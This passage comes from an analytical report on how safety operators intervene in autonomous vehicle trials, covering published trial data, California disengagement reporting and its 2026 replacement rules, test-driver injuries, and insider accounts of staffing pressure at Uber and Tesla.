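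The NTSB's regulations say that its investigations do not assign blame, and the law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages. But many people will read only the sentence on probable cause, which starts with the operator. She later agreed to plead guilty to endangerment, according to Green's website, Visual Expert.

The contributing factors are more useful than the probable cause to a developer planning a trial, because the developer can change them before the first drive. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, Sumwalt (2019) said the NTSB remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other developers doing similar tests.

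## What published field trials report about interventions

The public knows how Uber supervised its operators because the NTSB investigated a fatal crash. A few other trials have published intervention data or operator interviews without having had a crash. Most are university or government projects, and their vehicles still needed operators to intervene every few kilometres.

### Five trials

The University of Iowa ran one of the best-documented trials with a two-person crew. Its Transit shuttle bus drove a 47-mile loop of highways, small towns and gravel road around Iowa City. Whenever the safety driver took over, a co-pilot marked the moment in the data and spoke the reason into a voice recorder. Carney's *Phase 1 (Controlled-Access Divided Highway/Interstate) Evaluation Report* covers 12 drives in autumn 2021, when the automated driving system (ADS) drove 58 percent of the distance, nearly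 all of it on open roads. ADS for Rural America's *Phase 6 Evaluation Report* (2024) covers 20 drives in spring 2023. By then the ADS could handle the whole route, including traffic lights and car parks, and it drove about 99 percent of the distance.

A state-led project in Ohio used the same driving software, Apollo, in two Transit vans and a Chrysler Pacifica on rural and small-town roads near Athens. Each vehicle carried a driver and two assistants, who ran the computers and watched the software's display. The project's draft *Ohio Rural Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Project Final Evaluation Report* (2024) covers 331 runs between mid-2023 and February 2024.

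The Munich test by Seegert and colleagues is the most recent of the five. It took place over four days in September 2025 on a suburban route of up to 9.9 km with 13 traffic lights. A safety driver could take control, a software operator started and monitored the ADS, and a remote operator could guide or disengage the car.

The other two trials were bus services. Mi-Link, in Oxfordshire, used a 15-seat electric minibus in 2023. It first ran for five weeks on a 12-minute circuit of a business park with a 20 mph limit, then for seven weeks on a 10 km round trip to Didcot Parkway station, at up to 40 mph. Six experienced bus drivers served as safety operators, mostly in pairs, and took turns at the wheel every hour or two. Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024), in *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, interviewed all six and their trainer but did not count takeovers.

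In Fairfax County, Virginia, an EasyMile EZ10 shuttle ran between a Metrorail station and a shopping district at no more than 12 mph. A single safety operator could stop it or drive it with a remote-control unit. *Evaluation Tools for Low-Speed Automated Vehicle (LSAV) Transit Readiness of the Area* (Hong, Klauer and colleagues, 2022) analysed the shuttle's first seven months, starting in October 2020, and reported event rates per mile.

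Iowa, Ohio and Munich published totals, which give the following distances per event.

| Trial | Crew | Automated distance | Events | km per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carney (Iowa, 2021) | Driver and co-pilot | 532 km | 137 voluntary takeovers | 3.9 |
| ADS for Rural America (Iowa, 2023) | Driver and co-pilot | 1,530 km | 259 voluntary takeovers | 5.9 |
| Ohio Rural ADS Project (2023–24) | Driver and two assistants | About 4,200 km | 726 disengagements | 5.8 |
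| Seegert and colleagues (Munich, 2025) | Driver, software operator and remote operator | 236 km | 30 unplanned disengagements | 7.9 |

### What each trial counted

The last column can't be used to rank the vehicles because the trials counted different things. The Iowa trial counted expected takeovers. In the first phase, the software could not read traffic lights or recognise a lower speed limit, so the driver routinely took over in those situations. Lower limits, traffic lights, stop signs, highway exits and right turns account for 81 of the 137 takeovers.

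Seegert and colleagues count only unplanned events. By that rule, Iowa's first phase would have had at most 56 disengagements, or one every 9.5 km, which is better than Munich's rate of one every 7.9 km. However, the Iowa bus could not read traffic lights, while the Munich car passed 312 of 316 without a disengagement.

Ohio Rural ADS Project uses two definitions. One covers only cases in which the driver intentionally takes control. The other, used for the count of 726, covers every change from automated to manual mode, regardless of cause. Many of these changes lasted a few seconds, and some occurred because the system had failed to re-engage properly.

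The average also depends on how it is calculated. The Ohio team reports an average of 1.34 miles (about 2.2 km) between disengagements, but this covers only the 246 runs that had at least one. Dividing the total automated distance by the total number of disengagements gives 5.8 km. Some recordings were very short because of start-up problems, which probably lowered the team's average. Given these differences, the close match between the results from Ohio and from Iowa's last phase is probably a coincidence, even though both used Transit vans and Apollo.

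The term "safety-critical" is just as hard to compare. The Iowa trial, ADS for Rural America, applies it to events that require abrupt braking or acceleration, or a large steering correction. It recorded no such events in its last phase. In that phase, however, the ADS sometimes started to move at a red light or failed to stop for one, and the driver had to take over immediately. On one drive, the satellite positioning degraded and the bus drifted over the edge of its lane onto the rumble strips. Under the trial's definition, an intervention that stops the bus from running a red light is not safety-critical unless it requires an abrupt manoeuvre, even though it prevents a dangerous violation.

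Hong and colleagues use a broader definition of safety-critical events that includes conflicts in which someone came too close. They found 41 such events and no crashes. Because the definitions differ, comparing their 41 with Iowa's zero would help very little in judging which vehicle was safer.

### Reasons for taking over

Iowa's co-pilots recorded a reason for each of the 259 takeovers in the last phase. They fall roughly into these groups:

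- 84 (32 percent) were turns or lane changes that the driver judged unsafe, mostly because of approaching traffic.
- 60 (23 percent) happened because the bus could not get past a parked vehicle, could not park by itself, or had stopped in the middle of a junction.
- 46 (18 percent) followed apparent driving errors, such as abrupt braking, oversteering, crossing a lane line or responding wrongly to a traffic light.
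- 69 (27 percent) had other reasons, including 16 encounters with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users.

The first group of takeovers is the hardest to interpret. The bus's laser sensors often detected fast traffic too late for the bus to finish a turn safely. At the left turn onto Highway 22, where traffic travels at 55 mph, the ADS completed only 10 of 20 attempts. The driver had to judge the gap in traffic and guess whether the bus would pull out after hesitating. Some of these takeovers probably prevented a collision, and in others the bus might have waited. A counterfactual replay could help tell these cases apart, but the project's results don't include one.

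The Munich team used the car's logs to judge what would have happened without the interventions. They considered six of the 30 disengagements unnecessary. Another eight were deadlocks, and three prevented the car from breaking a traffic rule. The other 13 involved an object that the software had lost track of, a vehicle hidden from view, or a failure of steering or positioning. If only these 13 counted, the car would have driven 18 km per disengagement instead of 7.9.

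In the Munich trial, one expert classified the interventions from recordings, without the drivers' accounts of what they had seen. Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that the classes are subjective, and suggest debriefing drivers or recording short comments at the time. The Iowa trial did record such comments. Combining voice recordings like Iowa's with a log analysis like Munich's would explain interventions much better than either trial did.

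In Ohio, 229 events had no recorded reason, even though two assistants were on board to help. Crews could be busy, with 12 disengagements in one 29-minute run, two of them only 16 seconds apart. The causes in that run included oscillating steering, a tug on the wheel and traffic coming up quickly behind.

Operators made some takeovers because other drivers were impatient. In Iowa's first phase, the software could not drive the bus faster than 50 mph, even where the limit was 65. Carney lists 17 takeovers made because vehicles overtook the bus where passing was prohibited. The Ohio vans kept to the speed limit on roads where local drivers usually exceeded it, and queues formed behind them. Mi-Link's operators also took over in heavy traffic to avoid holding people up.

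These trials can't establish what share of interventions is precautionary. Munich's figure of 20 percent is the best available because it comes from an analysis of the logs, but it is based on only six events. Allowing for chance, the true share for that car, route and driver could be from about 10 to 37 percent.

### How operators decide

Mi-Link taught its operators a safety rule, "if in doubt, take back control". The trainer told the interviewers that the team liked the bus to be in automated mode as much as possible, but that safety came first. He had also encouraged operators to relax on their first few laps and override the system less often. This was sensible advice for nervous beginners, but it also showed them that the team preferred fewer overrides. One operator hinted that he knew more automated driving would produce more data.

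At first the operators took over "for every small reason", as one put it. The bus accelerated faster than they expected and sometimes drove closer to the kerb than they would have. In Ohio, drivers said they needed about 40 hours of operation to feel comfortable. Interventions in a short trial may therefore mostly reflect how operators first react to an unfamiliar vehicle.

With experience, the Mi-Link operators gave the bus more leeway. One learned to watch the kerb in his mirror before deciding whether to take over. Another waited until the bus started to cross the white line. If it came out of a junction on the wrong side of the road and there was no other traffic, he let it "settle itself". On one trip the bus mounted the kerb at a roundabout, and the operator did not take over immediately because the bus usually corrected itself.

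At least the last of these looks like a missed intervention under the rule the operators had learned. The operators were paying attention to the road, but they had watched the bus recover many times and reasonably expected it to recover again. Flower and colleagues warn that an operator who trusts the system too little in training may later trust it too much.

These operators were quicker to take over when passengers were on board, and often drove the stretches where they knew the bus tended to brake harshly. On the second service, a sign inside the bus showed passengers when it was driving itself, so they could tell when an operator had taken over. At least on Mi-Link, operators seem to have cared more about giving passengers a smooth ride than about showing off the automation. This may be typical of bus drivers, whose job includes looking after passengers, and less typical of test drivers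 carrying investors.

Riders in the last phase of the Iowa trial saw an average of 13 takeovers per drive. After the ride, the share who agreed that highly automated vehicles are reliable rose from 64 to 85 percent, but the share who believed they are safer than manually driven vehicles fell from 39 to 26 percent. There were only 39 riders, and the survey can't show that the takeovers caused either change. Still, a ride does not always have the reassuring effect that DG Cities found in the Endeavour trials.

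The Mi-Link interviews are also limited because the operators enjoyed the work and wanted to stay on the project, and because the researchers had no measurements to check the operators' accounts against. However, other members of the consortium confirmed that takeovers were common. *MultiCAV Project Partner Perspectives on the Mi-Link Autonomous Bus Services* (Clark, Gangoiti and Parkhurst, 2024) reports that the staff on board were not there "just in case" but "needed to intervene quite often".

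By the second service, most of the operators felt they no longer needed a colleague on board, and the bus company agreed to let them choose whether to work alone. Their confidence is weak evidence that working alone was safe. None of the operators reported trouble concentrating, and Flower and colleagues suggest that the frequent takeovers, short laps and changes of driver may have helped.

### How experience changes the count

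On Mi-Link, the operators said they took over less often for safety reasons as the weeks went by. The bus had improved and they had come to trust it more. Interviews can't separate the effects of these two changes.

Operators in Fairfax intervened more often over time. Hong and colleagues distinguish three kinds of event. In an E-stop, the shuttle's safety system braked hard, at about 0.3 g, which could slide an unbelted passenger off a seat. In a soft stop, the operator stopped the shuttle gently, at about 0.05 g. In a circumvention, the operator drove around an obstacle manually.

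Over the seven months of the Fairfax trial, soft stops became more frequent and E-stops apparently became rarer. Operators had learned where the shuttle was likely to brake hard, and they stopped it gently first. Operators of a similar shuttle in Ann Arbor, Michigan, also intervened more as their trial went on, often for passengers' comfort. The Fairfax shuttle could therefore seem to be getting worse if judged only by operators' actions, or better if judged only by E-stops, even if its software had not changed.

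The ADS in the Iowa trial could do far more by the last phase than in the first, but takeovers rose slightly, from 11.4 to 13.0 per drive, because it was now attempting the difficult parts of the route as well. Distance per takeover increased by about half. The drivers' opinions changed more. After half of their drives in the first phase, they were extremely concerned about unexpected situations confusing the system, compared with 15 percent of drives in the last. The surveys covered only two drivers in the first phase and three in the last, but they reflect the system's progress better than takeovers per drive do.

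### Finding events that the crew did not record

The Fairfax researchers also looked for problems without relying on interventions, by comparing the shuttle's GPS position with traffic-light data at two large junctions. At least once a week, the shuttle was still in the junction when its light was yellow or red, although it received signal data that should have prevented this. Only a few stops or takeovers occurred there, so a log of interventions would have missed most of these cases.

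None of them led to a safety-critical event. A slow shuttle caught by a changing light is also less alarming than a car that enters on red, and the operator may have been right to let the shuttle continue. But the same comparison could reveal a missed intervention like the one at the red light in the invented drive, even if neither operator noted it.

The researchers checked the E-stops in a similar way. EasyMile, the manufacturer, supplied the list of events, and trained reviewers at Virginia Tech watched the video of each one. They classed an E-stop as valid if they could see an obstacle or threat, and as invalid if they found no apparent reason. This outside review is useful, but it still depends on EasyMile to list every event.

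### Who counts and who publishes

Some intervention counts come entirely from outside testers. In 2024, the American company AMCI Testing drove a Tesla with the supervised version of its driving software for about 1,000 miles and recorded more than 75 interventions, or roughly one every 13 miles. An outside tester has no reason to keep the count low, though a high count attracts more attention. The result applies to the 2024 software, which Tesla has since changed, and the company now runs robotaxis without monitors in Texas. The result also can't be compared directly with the figures from Iowa or Munich, because the testers chose their own roads and decided when to intervene.

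A 2020 Australian review of automated vehicle trials found that organisations seldom shared their findings. Some later trials have been more open. The Iowa project's website, *Automated Driving Systems (ADS) for Rural America*, offers the project's data to anyone who wants to analyse it. A researcher could use it to check whether the three safety drivers took over at different rates on the same route. Ohio has promised to keep its data available to researchers for at least five years.

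Sharing operators' experience within a trial also matters. Mi-Link's operators filled in feedback forms for the developer, Fusion Processing. One operator reported that pressing the on-screen override icons in the wrong order could make the bus brake harshly, and Fusion corrected the problem. In Fairfax, Hong and colleagues found that neither the manufacturer nor the company managing the service had set up a way for operators to report their experience to the engineers. Operators there kept stopping the shuttle to prevent hard braking, but the engineers did not routinely hear why.

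Operators in these trials took over every few kilometres, so the results can't show how crews behave when failures are rare. Waymo reported one disengagement in about 11,000 miles for 2018. At that rate, an operator covering 200 miles a shift would go about 55 shifts between disengagements.

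## What mandatory records of test driving show

Waymo's 2018 rate is public because California made companies report it. From 2014, every company testing automated vehicles on the state's public roads had to report its disengagements once a year. These reports are the oldest public record of test driving. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) released the latest ones in February 2026 and abolished the requirement two months later.

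### What counted as a disengagement

The old legal definition appears in the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). With a test driver on board, companies had to report "a deactivation of the autonomous mode" in two situations. One was when "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected". The other was when "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" the driver to disengage and "take immediate manual control". Almost every important word left something for the company to decide:

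- "Deactivation" left out every missed intervention, such as the one at the red light in the invented drive.
- "Failure" had no threshold. A car that hesitates at a junction for ten seconds may be failing or being careful.
- "Detected" left out faults that neither the software nor the crew noticed.
- "Requires" could refer to what the driver reasonably believed at the time or to what an analyst concluded later.
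- "Immediate" left out planned handovers, such as switching to manual driving before a difficult junction.

The primary operator in that drive had good reason to think that safety required her to brake for the man behind the van, but according to the replay, it did not. A company could defend classifying her braking either as required for safety or as not required.

When the California DMV explained the 2026 changes, it described the old rule more broadly than the rule was worded, saying that companies had to report any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". One company could therefore report every takeover and another only the necessary ones, and both could believe they were complying.

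The reports also left out a lot of driving. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), they excluded driving on private roads, in other states, in simulation and with systems below SAE Level 3, which are designed for constant human supervision. They also excluded driving under deployment permits, which companies need for commercial service. This is a large gap, because Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, far more than all companies' test miles in California over roughly the same period. Once a company's software is good enough for commercial service on certain streets, most of its driving there disappears from the reports, which probably leaves the newer and harder work.

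### Waymo, Zoox and Nuro in 2025

Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California from December 2024 to November 2025, 4.192 million of them without a driver. SCVNews reported that they had driven about 4.5 million in the previous twelve months, 552,895 of them driverless. Consumer Watchdog (2026), a Californian advocacy group, took these figures for three companies from the state's data.

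| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro, Uber's robotaxi partner | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Zoox averaged about three times as many miles per disengagement as Waymo and 94 times as many as Nuro. Even the smaller gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because Zoox's 20 disengagements are consistent with a long-run average of about 39,000 to 99,000 miles, while the range for Waymo is about 16,600 to 22,400.

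The bigger problem is that the companies may not have counted the same things. Khan and colleagues, who analysed the reports for the US Department of Transportation, found that each company had its own definition of a reportable disengagement. Waymo, for example, simulated what would have happened without the driver's intervention and left out the harmless cases. In the threshold model, a similar filter raised the average distance per intervention about sixfold, twice the gap between Zoox and Waymo. The totals don't show whether Zoox used a stricter filter, drove easier streets, had more patient operators or had better software.

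Differences in counting are a less convincing explanation for the 94-fold gap between Zoox and Nuro. Nuro's software probably needed intervention more often, at least on the roads where Nuro was testing it. But the table doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the software, and even perfectly measured disengagement rates would not show the difference in injuries.

The California DMV states that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", but journalists have used them to compare companies for years. Matthews (2019), in *Waymo Had Fewest Autonomous Vehicle Disengagements in Calif*, reported that Waymo had the fewest disengagements per mile in 2018 and Apple the most. Apple ranked last partly because of its cautious takeover policy.

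### The dispute over using the reports

Consumer Watchdog used Nuro's figures to argue that Uber was moving too fast. Uber planned to put 20,000 robotaxis with Nuro's technology on the road, yet Nuro's average had fallen from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Its test mileage had also fallen, from 210,544 to 157,561. Comparing Nuro's own figures across years avoids the problem that companies define disengagements differently, as long as Nuro didn't change its definition.

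Mileage is the strongest part of the case because it doesn't depend on what counts as a disengagement. In California in 2025, Nuro drove only 4 percent of the distance needed to show a lower injury rate than human drivers have, so even a perfect record there would have established very little. Nuro may also have tested elsewhere, but California's reports would not include those miles.

Nuro's falling average is weaker evidence, since harder streets or more careful drivers could also explain it. An older Consumer Watchdog analysis, *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, used the reports to argue that driverless vehicles were not ready at all. Disengagement counts can't support such a general conclusion, because they don't show what the cars would have done without their drivers.

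The companies have long objected to disengagement counts. They told the California DMV that drivers often disengage for discretionary or routine reasons, and that other measures are more directly connected to safety. They also opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting. A count also gives every disengagement the same weight, whether a driver takes over to let a bus pull out or the software shuts down just before a crash. In October 2021, a test vehicle from the developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its software shutting down. The software had misclassified a harmless rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location.

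The best argument on the companies' side is Koopman's, that publishing a count of takeovers discourages drivers from taking over. The argument is sound, but it is at least as good a reason to sort takeovers by type as to stop collecting reports of them. The DMV sided with the industry and concluded that disengagement reports had not provided meaningful safety insights.

### What researchers got out of the records

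Khan and colleagues examined the 14,778 disengagements that companies reported for 2022 and 2023. The state let companies describe causes in their own words, and many reused the same few phrases. Only 4 percent of the descriptions were distinct. Bosch, which was new to the reports in 2023, wrote 137 of that year's 304 distinct descriptions.

Apple submitted 73 percent of all reports for 2022 and 49 percent for 2023, so statewide totals for those years reflect Apple's cautious policy more than the state of the technology.

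The most common cause over the two years was a wrong prediction of what other road users would do, at about 24 percent, followed by faulty planning of the car's own path, at 21 percent. But planning faults fell from 30 percent of reports in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023, while hardware, software and other system problems rose from 11 to 24 percent. Khan and colleagues attribute such swings partly to companies joining or leaving the programme and changing how they described events, so the fall in planning faults is poor evidence that the industry got better at planning.

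Earlier records were even harder to use. Khan and colleagues summarise a study by Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020), which covered 159,840 disengagements over 3.67 million miles between 2014 and 2018, or one every 23 miles. The researchers had to discard about 147,000 of them because two companies had described every driver takeover only as "operator takeover". After further exclusions, they had 5,731 left to analyse, less than 4 percent of the total.

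Another study that Khan and colleagues review sorted more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021 by whether anything had broken. It attributed 14 percent to faults and 69 percent to insufficiencies, in which the software runs as built but isn't good enough, for example because it misses an object. Many descriptions were ambiguous, so the researchers also watched more than ten hours of public videos of road tests and found a similar mix of insufficiencies. The distinction between faults and insufficiencies is important under the 2026 rules.

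### Documented and suspected gaming

There is good evidence that companies reported inconsistently. They used different definitions, Waymo used simulation to filter the disengagements it reported, and some companies submitted thousands of identical descriptions. This made the records less useful, and Waymo's filter also improved its figure, but none of this proves deceit. Waymo's practice was public knowledge and fits a reasonable reading of "requires".

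In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. The case is a good reason not to rely on a company's own account of an event, but it isn't evidence that Cruise or anyone else falsified disengagement counts.

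Companies have an incentive to leave awkward events out of their reports or to encourage drivers to hold back from taking control, so it is plausible that some do. The annual reports cannot confirm or refute this, because the reported disengagement rate would fall whether a company hid disengagements or improved its software. An investigator would need the vehicles' original logs or accounts from people who worked at the company to tell the difference.

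### The rules adopted in April 2026

The California DMV adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026. The final text is in its *Order to Adopt*, and its *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the starting dates. Five of the six kinds of report below apply to tests with a safety driver.

| Report | What it covers | With a safety driver? | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Crashes in California, in the federal format | Yes | 28 April 2026 |
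| Police notices | Traffic violations alleged by an officer | Yes | 1 July 2026 |
| System failures | Takeovers in response to a malfunction that keeps the ADS from driving reliably | Yes | 26 August 2026 |
| Hard braking | Braking by the ADS at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, with a loss of at least 3 m/s, where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher | Yes | 26 August 2026 |
| Distance | Miles that each vehicle drove in automated mode | Yes | 26 August 2026 |
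| Immobilisations | Stops in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve or drive the car | No, driverless only | 26 August 2026 |

Companies now report system failures, hard braking and distance every month instead of disengagements once a year. They must also say if there were no failures or hard-braking events. For each system failure, they give the time, a location precise to about 11 metres and an explanation of the cause that a non-technical reader can understand. Anyone with access to these reports could see whether failures cluster at one junction, although companies may redact confidential business information.

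Companies must now report a system failure even if it ended harmlessly when they replayed it in simulation. Waymo used to leave out such disengagements.

The rules also set minimum distances. Before a company can apply to test light vehicles without a driver, it must drive 50,000 automated miles with a test driver, throughout the operating domain in which it wants to go driverless. It must then drive another 50,000 miles without a driver before commercial deployment, for a total of at least 100,000, as Inside Global Tech explains. For heavy vehicles the minimum is 500,000 miles at each stage, and for low-speed vehicles 10,000 miles with a driver are enough to apply for driverless testing. To extend a driverless light-vehicle permit to a new area or type of road, a company must first drive 25,000 miles there with a driver on board.

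Fifty thousand miles is not a demanding test. Ten cars each driving 200 miles a day would finish in 25 days. At Waymo's 2025 rate, they would have two or three disengagements. Even a run with none would show only that the true rate was probably below one in about 17,000 miles. The rules set no maximum for failures, hard braking or collisions, but the DMV reviews those from the year before the application, so a company that wants a permit still has a reason to keep its counts low.

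Applicants must also describe their safety case, including for tests with a driver on board. The DMV lists 14 elements the description must cover, such as cybersecurity, maintenance and the response to incidents, and ten of them apply to tests with a driver. None is specifically about keeping that driver attentive. Companies must maintain a training programme and send the DMV an outline of it. The rules require only one test driver, so a company could still move from two operators to one, as Uber did in 2017.

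The DMV asks for a description of the evidence rather than all of it, because the full material can be long and highly technical. It may bring in outside experts to help with the review. The standard is that the vehicle must not pose an "unreasonable risk". Inside Global Tech notes that the rules don't define this term.

The DMV could previously only suspend or revoke a company's permit, but it can now also restrict the company's hours, area or fleet size, or require it to put a test driver back in the car.

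### How companies could improve the new figures

A company can report fewer system failures by reading "malfunction" narrowly. If only actual faults count, the 2021 figures suggest that about five in six of the disengagements caused by the technology would go unreported. The California DMV also includes cases in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", which makes the narrow reading harder to defend. But it wants to exclude conservative safety practices, and many takeovers could fit either description.

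The takeover behind the van is one of them. The software detected the man late, which could count as degraded performance, but the company could also call the takeover precautionary because the car would have stopped in time. The ban on using simulations covers events that are already system failures, but it doesn't clearly stop a company from using a replay to decide whether there was a failure.

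When a car with a safety driver on board gets stuck, as the one in Munich did eight times, the stop may not appear in the reports. Under California's rules, it would count as an immobilisation only if the car were driverless, and as a system failure only if the company decided that something had malfunctioned.

Hard braking is a more objective measure, since a computer can find the events in the vehicle's data. A company could still reduce the count by testing on slower streets, or by having operators brake gently before the software brakes hard, as operators in Fairfax did. The most dangerous option would be to program the car to brake at just under 5 m/s². Uber suppressed hard braking even without a reporting rule, and such a rule should not give developers another reason to do so. The DMV asks what object triggered the braking and how far away it was, which should help it distinguish a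 necessary stop for a cyclist from a needless one.

For driverless cars, the reporting rules are unclear about stops resolved by a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from a distance but doesn't drive it. Under the definition, a stop is an immobilisation only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away, so a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then moves off on a remote assistant's advice arguably doesn't qualify. But the DMV's reporting requirements include a command from a remote assistant among the ways to move an immobilised car, so the DMV should clarify whether such stops count. The answer could greatly change the number of immobilisations reported. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, although they eventually completed their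 trips.

Companies can meet the mileage requirement mostly on easy roads. They have to test throughout the operating domain, but the rules don't say how to divide the miles within it. They also don't require the miles to come from the software version that will drive without a safety operator. In a safety case, a company can describe its favourable evidence at length and its failures briefly, so outside reviewers would be valuable.

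Police notices are the hardest to manipulate because an officer starts the process. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company has to forward it to the DMV. These notices probably leave out most violations, such as the invented test car entering an empty junction on red, which no officer would have seen.

The new records are harder to manipulate than a single annual count, as long as someone at the DMV compares them, because improving one can worsen another. An operator who brakes early to avoid a hard-braking report may create a system failure report instead, and software that brakes too gently may cause more collisions.

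### Injuries to test drivers

Test drivers can be hurt without any disengagement. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* describes workplace-safety records that the news site TechCrunch obtained from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. They show at least 24 injuries, such as whiplash and sprains, to Waymo and Zoox test drivers from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. One driver missed 175 days of work after a Waymo car braked hard for children in its path. Another heard a crack when his hand was caught in a fast-turning steering wheel as the car unexpectedly reversed.

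Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries for 2025 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that, as of July 2026, their cars still braked too hard at almost any speed when the software detected something that wasn't there.

Zoox had the best disengagement rate of the three companies in the 2025 table. This is consistent with the drivers' complaints, because a car that brakes violently and then drives on by itself has not disengaged. California's hard-braking reports should now include some of these events, but not those on streets with speed limits below 35 mph.

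The injury records suggest that operators risk being hurt if they wait to take over. An operator who has already had whiplash has a good reason to take over before the car reaches a spot where it tends to brake unnecessarily. The records don't show which company is safer, because they cover several cities and don't include the distance driven. Some of the stops may also have been correct, as the one for the children probably was.

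## What insiders say about pressure on operators and on the figures

Most evidence of pressure inside test programmes comes from leaked messages, interviews and lawsuits. The Zoox drivers' complaints, for example, are public because the drivers talked to a reporter. Insiders can describe instructions that a company would never publish, but many have a grievance, and companies seldom answer in detail.

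Insiders describe pressure to drive more miles with fewer staff, to intervene seldom so that the figures look good, and to intervene late so that engineers get more data. News reports often treat these pressures as one, although they would affect an operator differently. In the invented drive, an operator under pressure for mileage might be alone and tired when the man steps out from behind the van. If she worried about the figures, she might hesitate because braking would add to her count of interventions. If her job was to collect data, she would deliberately brake late, and her managers would value the recording. The evidence is strongest for the pressure for mileage, at least at Uber.

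### More miles with fewer people

On 13 March 2018, five days before the Tempe crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed the head of the self-driving unit, Eric Meyhofer, and six other executives and lawyers. He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator's poor behaviour or the technology. He also wrote that the cars were hitting things every 15,000 miles and that in February a car had been damaged nearly every other day. The Information obtained the email and published it in December 2018.

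Miller wanted Uber to put two people back in each vehicle. According to The Verge's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving program just days before fatal collision* (2018), he also argued that Uber could cut its fleet by as much as 85 percent without slowing development, because the cars already collected "more than enough data". With the full cut and two people per vehicle, Uber would have needed only about 30 percent as many operators, and would mainly have lost mileage.

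Miller wrote his email before the crash, so hindsight can't have shaped it. Gizmodo reports that The Information checked his claims with 15 former and five current employees. The executives reportedly never replied, though Miller's superior told him the team would look into it. According to Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, Uber's public statement didn't dispute the email, and the company said its internal safety review had covered the same points.

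Miller's numbers are roughly consistent with each other. In late 2017, Uber said it had driven a million miles in 100 days, or about 10,000 miles a day. At that pace, a collision every 15,000 miles would mean one every day and a half. The NTSB lists far fewer earlier crashes and incidents, 37 in about 18 months, but its list covers only cars in automated mode. Miller probably also counted damage from manual driving.

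Business Insider's *Uber employees describe a stressful and 'ridiculous' culture* also reports, citing half a dozen employees and internal documents, that Meyhofer wanted to show Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, impressive metrics such as miles driven. Ryan Kelley, a former operator in Pittsburgh, told the reporters that the whole team was under intense pressure to log miles in December 2017. Rebooting after a stop could take up to an hour, and managers made it clear that drivers should avoid even toilet breaks.

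Uber fired Kelley in January 2018. The company said that he had let a car roll through a stop sign, had not reported it, and later admitted this. Kelley denies that it happened and believes he was fired for raising safety concerns. He has a grievance, but one detail of his account has outside support. He said that drivers got two 10-minute breaks and a 30-minute lunch, while Uber said they could take short breaks as needed. The NTSB recorded that the operator in Tempe got exactly the breaks Kelley described.

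Kelley's story also includes a manager who acted on a complaint. Drivers had reported headaches from a car that kept braking hard for pedestrians on the pavement. The manager, who was responsible for safety, rode in the car and then suspended driving on that route until engineers fixed the problem. In February 2018, an internal memo reminded supervisors that operators who felt too tired to drive could go home without being disciplined. An operator who had heard that she should delay going to the toilet may not have believed that assurance.

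Uber told the NTSB that using one operator per car let it run more cars, which confirms the part of this story that matters most for crew size. Business Insider quotes a software engineer who compared the lone operator's extra tagging work to looking at a phone 10 to 15 percent of the time. It also describes an angry email that a lead safety driver sent to Meyhofer a couple of days before the crash, objecting to the loss of the second person. This may have been a separate warning or a loose description of Miller's email, so it is safer not to count them as two warnings.

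In a staff survey from October 2018, 82 percent of Uber's self-driving unit said they felt able to report safety concerns without retaliation. The result is weak evidence of how operators felt the previous winter, because the survey took place seven months after the crash, when Uber was already changing its safety rules, and it covered office staff as well as operators.

### One manager for 38 operators

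The newest allegation about staffing concerns supervisors. Javier Medrano managed the people in Houston who tested Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driving software, on public roads. On 27 July 2026, he filed a federal lawsuit himself, alleging that Tesla fired him for raising safety concerns. The fullest account is Independent en Español's *Probadores de autos autónomos de Tesla habrían estado tan saturados*.

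Medrano says he alone was responsible for 38 operators, who drove in three shifts around the clock. He calls this a breach of a mandatory safety ratio of 15 to 1. The ratio comes from an internal chat message of May 2024. According to the complaint, Tesla's Autopilot director said in that message that he wanted about one lead for every 15 drivers. That sounds more like a staffing goal than a safety limit, and a court may have to decide which it was.

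Medrano's workload looks unmanageable. He was supposed to review driving clips, ride along with operators every week and handle incidents. Spending an hour a week with each of the 38 operators would have taken 38 hours before he reviewed any clips. If the shifts were equal, only about 13 operators were working at any one time, but he was on call for all 38, including at night.

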